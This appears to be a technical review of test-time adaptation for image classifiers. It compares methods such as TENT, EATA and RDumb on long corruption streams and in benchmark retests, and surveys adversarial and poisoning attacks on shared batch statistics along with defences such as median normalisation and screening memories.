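The table gives ResNet-50's mean accuracy in per cent. The first column is for the 750,000-image stream at severity 5 and averages ten orderings of the corruptions. Each CCC column averages nine runs. CPL (conjugate pseudo-labels) uses a loss function found by meta-learning.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
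| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| BN statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as becoming less accurate than the unadapted model, which is broader than predicting the same class for every image. By that definition, TENT, RPL, SLR, CPL and CoTTA collapsed at all three CCC difficulties, and ETA collapsed on Medium and Hard. Re-estimating BN statistics cannot fail in this way, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Only EATA and RDumb did better than BN statistics on CCC.

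ETA looked stable and beat EATA on the shorter stream, but its accuracy was close to zero on CCC-Medium, which shows why stream length matters. SLR's results on CCC-Easy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so it may have avoided collapse in some of them.

Press and colleagues mostly followed the original implementations, whose settings came from much shorter tests. A lower learning rate might have delayed the failures, but it would also have slowed adaptation.

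They also reproduced a slow failure in a problem with two features and two classes. One direction in the data separates the classes, and the corruption adds noise mostly at right angles to it. The model is a batch normalisation layer followed by a linear classifier, and the layer's scales are adapted by minimising entropy. Accuracy rises and stays high under moderate noise, but under stronger noise it rises and then falls, because the classifier starts using the noisy direction to make confident predictions.

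In both this model and a real ResNet-50, the scales kept growing during adaptation. In the ResNet-50, the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be a poor warning sign. Press and colleagues conclude that penalising changes to the weights is not enough to prevent collapse. In their results, however, such a penalty helped a great deal on CCC-Medium, where ETA scored 1.1% and EATA, which is ETA with the penalty, scored 35.4%.

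### Resetting every 1,000 steps

RDumb is ETA with a periodic reset. It uses the same entropy and similarity filters but restores the source weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images (64,000 images), whether or not adaptation has gone wrong.

Press and colleagues chose the interval on the held-out corruptions at severity 5, repeated to make a stream of 750,000 images.

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
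|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Resetting too often wastes time on relearning, but any interval of 500 steps or more works about equally well. ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then gets worse more slowly than it improved. The period of lower accuracy after a reset is therefore much shorter than the one it prevents.

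CoTTA also restores each weight about once every 1,000 steps, yet it collapsed. One difference is that RDumb restores all the weights together, so no damage survives the reset, while CoTTA leaves restored weights among damaged ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference, because CoTTA also trains more parameters and uses a different loss.

Resetting helped some networks far more than others. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the nine networks tested.

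| Network | Medium, unadapted | Medium, EATA | Medium, RDumb | Hard, unadapted | Hard, EATA | Hard, RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 17.3 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 22.0 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
| MaxViT | 45.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 22.0 |
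| Swin transformer | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

RDumb beat EATA on seven of the nine networks in CCC-Medium but only five in CCC-Hard, where it also did worse than the unadapted Swin transformer. Resetting the model limits how long damage can last, but it doesn't make adaptation useful during the 1,000 steps before each reset.

RDumb is also less sensitive than EATA to the entropy threshold. When Press and colleagues raised the threshold from $0.4\log C$ to $0.7\log C$, EATA's accuracy on CCC fell almost to chance, but RDumb's did not.

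### The objection to EATA's regulariser

Press and colleagues object that EATA's official code computes the importance scores for its penalty from clean ImageNet validation images, although a fully test-time method should have no access to clean data. ImageNet-C is made from the same validation images, so the code can use clean copies of images that later appear in the test. This makes the comparison with methods that use only corrupted images uneven.

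Press and colleagues therefore computed the scores from the first 2,000 images of the test stream. Their EATA results are for this modified version, which may be weaker than the original. On a stream of the 15 corruptions at severity 5 with no resets, Niu and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 48.0% for the original EATA on a ResNet-50, and Yu and colleagues measured 47.8%. Both figures are above RDumb's 46.5%, although Press and colleagues averaged over ten orders of the corruptions. RDumb's advantage over the original EATA is therefore not established on short streams, and none of these tests covered the original on CCC.

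The strength of the penalty also matters. A weight of 100 worked best on the held-out corruptions and gave the modified EATA 46.7% accuracy on the joined stream, slightly more than RDumb. The original weight of 2,000 gave only 41.8% on that stream but raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 3.8% to 8.7%. Press and colleagues kept 2,000 because it had the better average on CCC.

On the vision transformer, raising the weight of EATA's penalty from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000 lowered accuracy on CCC-Medium from 38.5% to 27.8% and then 16.5%. This is surprising, because a strong penalty should hold the model close to its source state, which scores 42.0%. The step size may explain the drop. For a parameter with importance $\omega$, a gradient step on the penalty multiplies the distance from the source value by $1-2\eta\lambda\omega$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight of the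 penalty. If $\eta\lambda\omega$ is greater than 1, each step moves the parameter further from its source value. Computing the importance scores from corrupted images could make this more likely, because gradients are often larger on images the model classifies with low confidence. Press and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What the retests of 2023 found

Several groups retested the main methods under common conditions in 2023. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced the TTAB benchmark and compared ten methods. In Danilowski and colleagues' summary of its findings, the methods were sensitive to their settings, depended heavily on the model they adapted, and had limited robustness across kinds of shift.

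Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, chose each method's settings using substitute measures that need no test labels. These measures worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only selection strategies that worked consistently used a few labelled test images or the original training data. Only one adaptation method was robust to the choice of settings, and it resets the model at every step.

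The choice of network can change which method looks best. Yu and colleagues tested methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, restarting adaptation before each corruption. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 43.8% for TENT, 45.9% for SAR and 48.3% for EATA. With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it was 51.1%, 63.3% and 64.8%. On the transformer, EATA needed a single pass to match SHOT's 64.4%. CoTTA reached 44.4% overall but only 2.9% on snow, where the unadapted transformer reached 15.8%.

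Methods that do well on corruptions may do little for other shifts. In the same benchmark, new batch statistics raised accuracy by 13.5 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 2.3 points on DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. On Office-Home, they lowered accuracy slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that a change of style alters the means and variances less than noise or blur does. T3A, which adjusts only the classifier, was the best online method on these style datasets, but on ImageNet-C it did no better than the unadapted network. The networks for the style datasets had an extra bottleneck layer, which may have favoured T3A.

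For *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reran eight online methods on vision transformers. They found that transformers coped well with many kinds of shift, that many of the methods needed large batches, and that stable optimisation mattered most with single images. They reset the model after each kind of shift, so their results provide little evidence about long streams.

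Most of these comparisons set no limit on how long a method could take. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* instead presents images at a constant speed, so slower methods adapt on fewer of them. Under this constraint, SHOT (2020) does better than SAR (2023).

Some of these findings are now out of date. Later results from SAR² and OriTTA show that some methods can now handle single images. Tests also cover more kinds of stream. Danilowski and colleagues mention UniTTA, which simulates 36 scenarios, and Maharana and colleagues describe streams in which corruptions return unpredictably or last for different lengths of time. Few methods have results on those streams, and the results are generally worse.

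Comparisons now also cover vision-language models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) attributes stable gains mainly to the evidence in the test images and to reliable substitutes for labels. It leaves open how a system could choose the best kind of adaptation while running, a problem that TTAB raised for classifiers and that remains unsolved for these models too.

TENT's results on transformers are mixed. It raised the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' transformer from 31.6% to 51.1% by training the affine parameters of its layer normalisation. On a street-scene model with layer normalisation, it lowered the overlap with the true regions from 56.7% to 54.2%. Maharana and colleagues cite this drop and say that methods built on batch normalisation fail on transformers for structural reasons, but Yu and colleagues' result is an exception.

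### When TENT beats batch statistics

Guha Majumdar and Saha's August 2026 study of CIFAR-10-C also shows when entropy steps are worth adding to new batch statistics. They compared BN statistics, TENT and their own version of EATA on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, using a 28-layer wide ResNet, 10,000 images per combination and batches of 200. Each method started from a fresh copy of the source model for every combination. TENT and EATA took one step per batch, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001.

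The table gives the change in accuracy from the unadapted network, in percentage points. The first five rows average over severities.

| Images | BN statistics | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 combinations | +12.2 | +13.3 | +12.3 |
| Weather | +4.6 | +5.1 | +4.6 |
| Digital | +7.3 | +8.4 | +7.3 |
| Blur | +14.4 | +15.4 | +14.5 |
| Noise | +25.9 | +28.0 | +26.1 |
| Impulse noise, severity 5 | +36.7 | +39.9 | +36.9 |
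| Brightness, severity 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

TENT's lead over BN statistics grew with severity, from 0.5 points at severity 1 to 1.9 points at severity 5. The lead was largest on impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest combination, where the unadapted network was 27.1% accurate. All three methods lowered accuracy for brightness at severities 1 to 3 and for fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1, and TENT lowered it the most in these cases. For fog at severity 2, BN statistics and EATA lowered accuracy but TENT did not.

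Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking is not certain because the 95% intervals for the three average gains overlap. This reading is too cautious, since the intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave far more to recover than others, which affects all three methods alike. A test of the difference between TENT and BN statistics on each combination would be more informative, but the study does not report one.

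Larger batches did not always help TENT. On six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, accuracy with BN statistics rose from 82.3% to 83.4% and then 83.6% as the batch size grew from 32 to 128 and then 512. TENT's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%, then fell to 84.8%. TENT may have had too few updates at the largest batch size, because 10,000 images allow only 20 steps at 512, compared with 79 at 128. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not vary the number of steps independently of batch size.

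They also ran 256 batches of severity-5 images without resetting the model, and no method collapsed. Gaussian noise appeared twice in this stream, and TENT's accuracy on it rose from 74.4% to 76.4%. BN statistics scored 72.46% both times, which would be unlikely with new images, so some of TENT's gain may come from repeated images. The stream is also much shorter than CCC.

Press and colleagues also saw no collapse in a longer CIFAR-10-C test, in which they ran TENT on 100 million images. Maharana and colleagues, however, say that TENT's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the 15 corruptions, or only 1.5 million images. They do not give the settings behind that figure, and a higher learning rate could explain the difference.

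### Why EATA was almost inactive

On average, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points from that of BN statistics and by 1.08 points from TENT's. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute EATA's closeness to BN statistics to its reliability filter, which drops uncertain images, but they do not report how many images passed. The similarity filter is a more likely cause.

That filter drops an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction $p$ and the running average of past predictions is too high. If the average gives all $C$ classes equal probability, the similarity is

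$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}\,\lVert p\rVert}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}},$$

because the length $\lVert p\rVert$ of a list of probabilities is at most 1. With 1,000 classes, the lowest possible value is 0.03, and with ten classes it is 0.32. Guha Majumdar and Saha set the limit to 0.05, the value for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10-C, with well-mixed batches and a nearly even average, almost no image could pass. Niu and colleagues had used 0.4 for CIFAR-10, which lets confident predictions through.

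One wrong setting can therefore disable a method without lowering its score much. The result does not show that EATA is inactive on small images, since in Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, EATA reached 81.5%, compared with 79.8% for TENT and 79.0% for BN statistics.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also computed the importance scores from 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, a practice Press and colleagues object to. This cannot have made much difference, because EATA hardly changed the parameters that the penalty protects.

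### ImageNet-C scores in 2026

The July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues collects ImageNet-C errors from earlier papers without rerunning the methods. The table lists some of these errors alongside results from two direct tests. All the figures are for a ResNet-50 at severity 5, with the corruptions presented one after another. Only RDumb resets the model.

| Method | Maharana and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Press and colleagues |
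|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| BN statistics | 65.2 | not listed | 68.5 |
| TENT | 62.5 | 62.9 | 84.4 |
| EATA | 58.8 | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| SAR | 57.2 | 59.5 | not tested |
| CoTTA | 56.2 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| PALM | 55.2 | not tested | not tested |
| RMT | 54.8 | not tested | not tested |
| RDumb | not listed | not tested | 53.5 |

RMT, which has the lowest error in the survey, combines a slowly updated teacher, a memory of test images, and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. PALM uses the model's uncertainty to decide which layers to train.

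The three columns agree on the unadapted network but on little else. CoTTA's error is about ten points lower in the survey than in either direct test, and TENT's differs by more than 20 points between the two direct tests. The survey uses 5,000 images per corruption, 75,000 in all, and the stream used by Press and colleagues is ten times as long. A shorter stream gives a method less time both to learn and to fail. Settings and the order of the corruptions also differ, so a gap of a few points between columns is not evidence that one method is better.

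Other methods have also recorded lower errors on this network than RMT's 54.8%. The direct tests give 52.2% for EATA and 53.5% for RDumb, and Tan and colleagues reported 50.5% for EATA-C on a network trained with random layer skipping. With a restart before each corruption, Yu and colleagues measured 51.7% for EATA after one pass and 49.0% after ten. Both errors are higher than SLR's 46.9% after five passes.

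Errors are much lower on vision transformers. EATA-C had an error of 33.3% at severity 5 without resets. In 2026, Jung and colleagues reported 35.1% for ReCAP with their channel-mixing module, at the same severity and in their basic setting.

Benchmarks still commonly reset methods between corruptions. *Tempora*, a 2026 study of how useful adaptation is under time limits, does this when testing nine methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. Resetting suits a study of speed, but it means that TENT and ETA, which both collapsed on CCC-Medium, never run for more than 782 steps without a reset.

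## Malicious and irrelevant inputs in the test batch

Unlike a fixed classifier, an adapting classifier's prediction for one image can depend on the other images it receives, so if many people share the model, one user's images can change the predictions for another's. Harmful images may come from an attacker, or they may just be irrelevant, such as images of unknown objects or pure noise.

### How one image affects another

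A malicious or irrelevant image immediately affects every other image in its batch through the batch statistics. It also affects later batches through the affine parameters, because the change made by a gradient step lasts until later steps or a reset undo it.

Suppose a channel has one value per image, and its values over a batch of 200 ordinary images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of replacing some of these images with others.

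| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Ordinary value of 1 becomes | Ordinary value of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary images | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 199 ordinary, 1 with a value of 20 | 0.10 | 1.73 | 0.52 | −0.64 |
| 160 ordinary, 40 with a value of 3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.27 | −1.07 |

A single extreme image moves the mean by $20/200=0.1$ and shrinks the differences between ordinary images by about 40%. The 40 images in the last row have unremarkable values, but together they move the mean six times as far. An ordinary value of 0.5 then becomes negative, and a ReLU directly after the layer would set it to zero if $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. Pixel values are limited, so an attacker can't choose activations freely, but small shifts in many channels can add up from layer to layer.

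### Attacks through the batch statistics

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measures how much harm a few malicious images can do. The attacker knows the model's current parameters, can see the other images in the batch, and adds the malicious ones. The attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong label to one chosen image, which the attacker does not alter. The table gives the success rate in per cent for batches of 200 at severity 3.

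| Benchmark | Malicious images | BN statistics | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8 | 75.7 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5 | 98.7 | 96.0 |

The attack works only through the batch statistics and does not rely on the gradient step. BN statistics adaptation is therefore the most exposed method, even though it updates no parameters by gradient descent.

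In a second version of the attack, the attacker tries to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. With 20 malicious images per batch, TENT's error on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. An unadapted ResNet-50 gets about 60% wrong at this severity, so adapting under this attack is worse than not adapting at all.

In these tests the malicious images could look like anything, and a person checking the batch might notice them. When Wu and colleagues limited the attacker to nearly invisible changes to real photographs, the attacker needed 32 images out of 200 to reach a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C.

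### Test-time poisoning

An attacker who cannot see the model or the other users' images can still try to make the model adapt in a harmful way. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training set, but has no access to the target network's architecture, parameters or outputs. The attacker prepares poisoned images using a substitute network and submits them as any other user would.

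Poisoned test images harmed TENT and RPL less than test-time training and DUA, which gradually updates the stored batch statistics using altered copies of one image at a time. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images, a ResNet-18 adapted with TENT had lost 12.5 points of accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 15.2 on images with changed contrast. With RPL, the losses were 7.7 and 10.1 points. When each image in the stream had a 20% chance of being poisoned, TENT lost 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 on those with changed contrast.

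Cong and colleagues measured these losses on benign images, with batch statistics computed from those images, so the damage came from $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Their attack needed thousands of poisoned images, whereas Wu and colleagues needed at most a few dozen in the victim's own batch.

DUA and test-time training failed much faster. Ten poisoned images, which were ordinary pictures with random noise added, cut DUA's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. A faulty sensor might therefore do similar harm without an attacker. Test-time training updates the whole feature extractor, and 100 poisoned images cut its accuracy on images with frosted-glass blur from 61.9% to 27.0%.

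DUA can recover if benign images follow the poisoned ones. After either 50 or 500 poisoned images, 500 benign images brought its accuracy back to about 66% on the same kind of blur. When the benign images came first and the 500 poisoned ones last, accuracy was 44.4%.

### A more limited attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both threat models assume too much. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's current parameters and other people's images, which a cloud service would not normally reveal. Cong and colleagues, as Su, Li and colleagues describe their setting, assume that the attacker can submit all the poisoned images before anyone else uses the model, which an attacker could not count on. Su, Li and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows only the original network, sees the predictions for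 its own images, and submits poisoned batches between benign ones.

They adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and added two of their own. One produces images that leave the model very uncertain, and the other produces images that the model confidently mislabels. The table gives the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, where the unadapted network's error is 43.8%. ROID is a later method that keeps mixing the source weights back into the adapted ones.

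| Method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues | Attack of Cong and colleagues | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That is true of CoTTA and ROID here, but TENT and RPL do far worse than no adaptation. On ImageNet-C, however, the strongest attack raised TENT's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted network's 82.1%.

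Their setting also favours the attacker in some ways, because half of the stream is poisoned and each pixel can change by up to 30% of its range, which would often be visible. But poisoned and benign images don't share a batch, and the attack of Wu and colleagues depends on shared statistics. Its weak results here are therefore little evidence that a service would be safe if it put several users' images in one batch.

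*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack on shared batches by an attacker who knows only the original network. The attack tries to change the predicted labels of images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch, without changing other predictions. With one kind of mark, it succeeded on 89.6% of marked images under TENT on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. EATA and SAR gave little or no extra protection, with success rates of 90.2% and 95.9% respectively on CIFAR-10-C, and 95.2% and 97.0% on ImageNet-C. The overall mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator without labels might not notice the attack.

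The damage can also spread between models. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies devices that adapt separately and regularly combine their updates. Poisoned images on one device harmed the models on the others, and the harm was worse when the devices combined updates more often.

### Unknown objects and pure noise

Images can harm adaptation even if nobody designed them to. In *SoTTA*, Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) mixed several kinds of irrelevant images into CIFAR-10-C and measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images only. Their method, also called SoTTA (screening-out test-time adaptation), builds on NOTE and SAR.

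SoTTA learns from a small memory instead of the incoming batch. It stores an image only if the model's confidence in its prediction exceeds a threshold, because the model tends to be less confident about irrelevant images. It also keeps the predicted classes in the memory balanced, because the model often assigns most irrelevant images to a few classes. SoTTA then moves the batch statistics slowly towards those of the memory and trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with SAR's two-step update, which limits the harm from any irrelevant images that still enter the memory.

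The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. "Unknown objects" are images of other classes, "distant images" also differ in appearance, and "adversarial" images are deliberately harmful.

| Method | None added | Unknown objects | Distant images | Adversarial | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| BN statistics | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
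| TENT | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 36.0 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 |

The source of the harm depends on the type of image. With random noise in the batch, BN statistics adaptation loses 23.6 points and TENT loses 28.9, so most of TENT's loss probably comes from the shared statistics. With unknown objects, BN statistics adaptation loses only 1.8 points but TENT loses 6.7, which suggests that most of TENT's loss comes from the gradient steps.

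EATA has the highest accuracy of these methods on the pure stream but the lowest on the stream with noise, despite its entropy filter. The filter only decides which images contribute to the gradient, and the images it discards have already entered the batch statistics. RoTTA and SoTTA, which both use a memory and slow statistics, lose much less accuracy. Both are more accurate with adversarial images than with none, possibly because the longer stream gives them more updates.

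### Defences and their costs

Keeping part of the source statistics limits how far a batch can shift the statistics a layer uses. With a weight of 0.6 on the stored values, the single extreme image in the earlier example moves the mean by 0.04 instead of 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that weights up to about 0.6 reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C only a little. They also used only stored statistics in some of the last layers, where their attack had shifted the values most. With 20 malicious images per batch, the two changes together roughly halved the attack's success against an ordinary network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

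*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median. A single bad value can shift the mean by any amount, but a minority of bad values cannot push the median outside the range of the good ones. The table gives the success rate of targeted attacks when the attacker knows the model, the defence and the whole batch. Malicious images make up 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch and 10% of each ImageNet-C batch.

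| Method | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, median | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN statistics | 83.9 | 19.2 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| TENT | 72.4 | 18.4 | 91.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixed source and batch statistics | 33.9 | 8.8 | 32.2 | 1.1 |
| Moving-average statistics | 18.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| SoTTA | 21.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.8 |

Without an attack, the median raises the error of BN statistics adaptation from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Moving averages also resist attack well, but they adapt more slowly when the corruption changes.

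MedBN uses the median only to protect the centre. It still computes the variance as the average squared distance from the median, so the extreme image in the example would still give a standard deviation of 1.73. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which defended strongly but lowered accuracy substantially. A large group of images can also shift the median itself. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, the 40 images with a value of 3 move the median to about 0.32, just over half as far as they move the mean.

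Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. They argue that the median works largely by hiding the gradients an attacker needs, and they avoid this by preparing the malicious images on the original network with ordinary batch normalisation. The very low attack success rates on ImageNet-C may therefore overstate how safe the median is.

Entropy filtering helps against images for which the model's predictions are uncertain, but attackers can make images for which its predictions are confident. When Park and colleagues filtered batches that were 20% malicious, at least 15% of the remaining images were malicious, both for ETA and for SoTTA. SoTTA's resistance in the table is therefore more likely to come from its slowly updated statistics than from its filtering.

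Su and colleagues added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Defences | Confident wrong labels | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Entropy filter | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Filter, altered copies and slow teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Training the model to give altered copies of an image the same prediction helps most against confident wrong labels, though the extra copies take more computing time. CoTTA, which uses altered copies and a slowly updated teacher model, cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on CIFAR-10-C to about 13%, but a simple change to the attacker's images brought it back to about 41%.

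*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces SAFER, a wrapper for adaptation methods. SAFER compares the features of the original images with those of several blurred or otherwise altered versions, drops the version that agrees least with the rest, and averages the remaining predictions. The adaptation method then learns from that average. SAFER made several methods more robust on collections of photographs and drawings, but Koziak and Guo did not test it on corruption benchmarks. Its agreement score is averaged over the whole batch, so a few malicious images among many ordinary ones might hardly change it.

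Resets can remove harmful changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but they do not stop malicious images from affecting others through shared batch statistics. BN statistics adaptation updates no parameters, so it has nothing to reset and is still easy to attack. Group and layer normalisation remove this weakness because they compute statistics separately for each image, so an attack on a network that uses them has to work through the parameter updates. A service with batch normalisation could instead give each user separate batches and a separate copy of the adapted parameters, but this would take more memory, and the statistics would be less reliable for users with few images.
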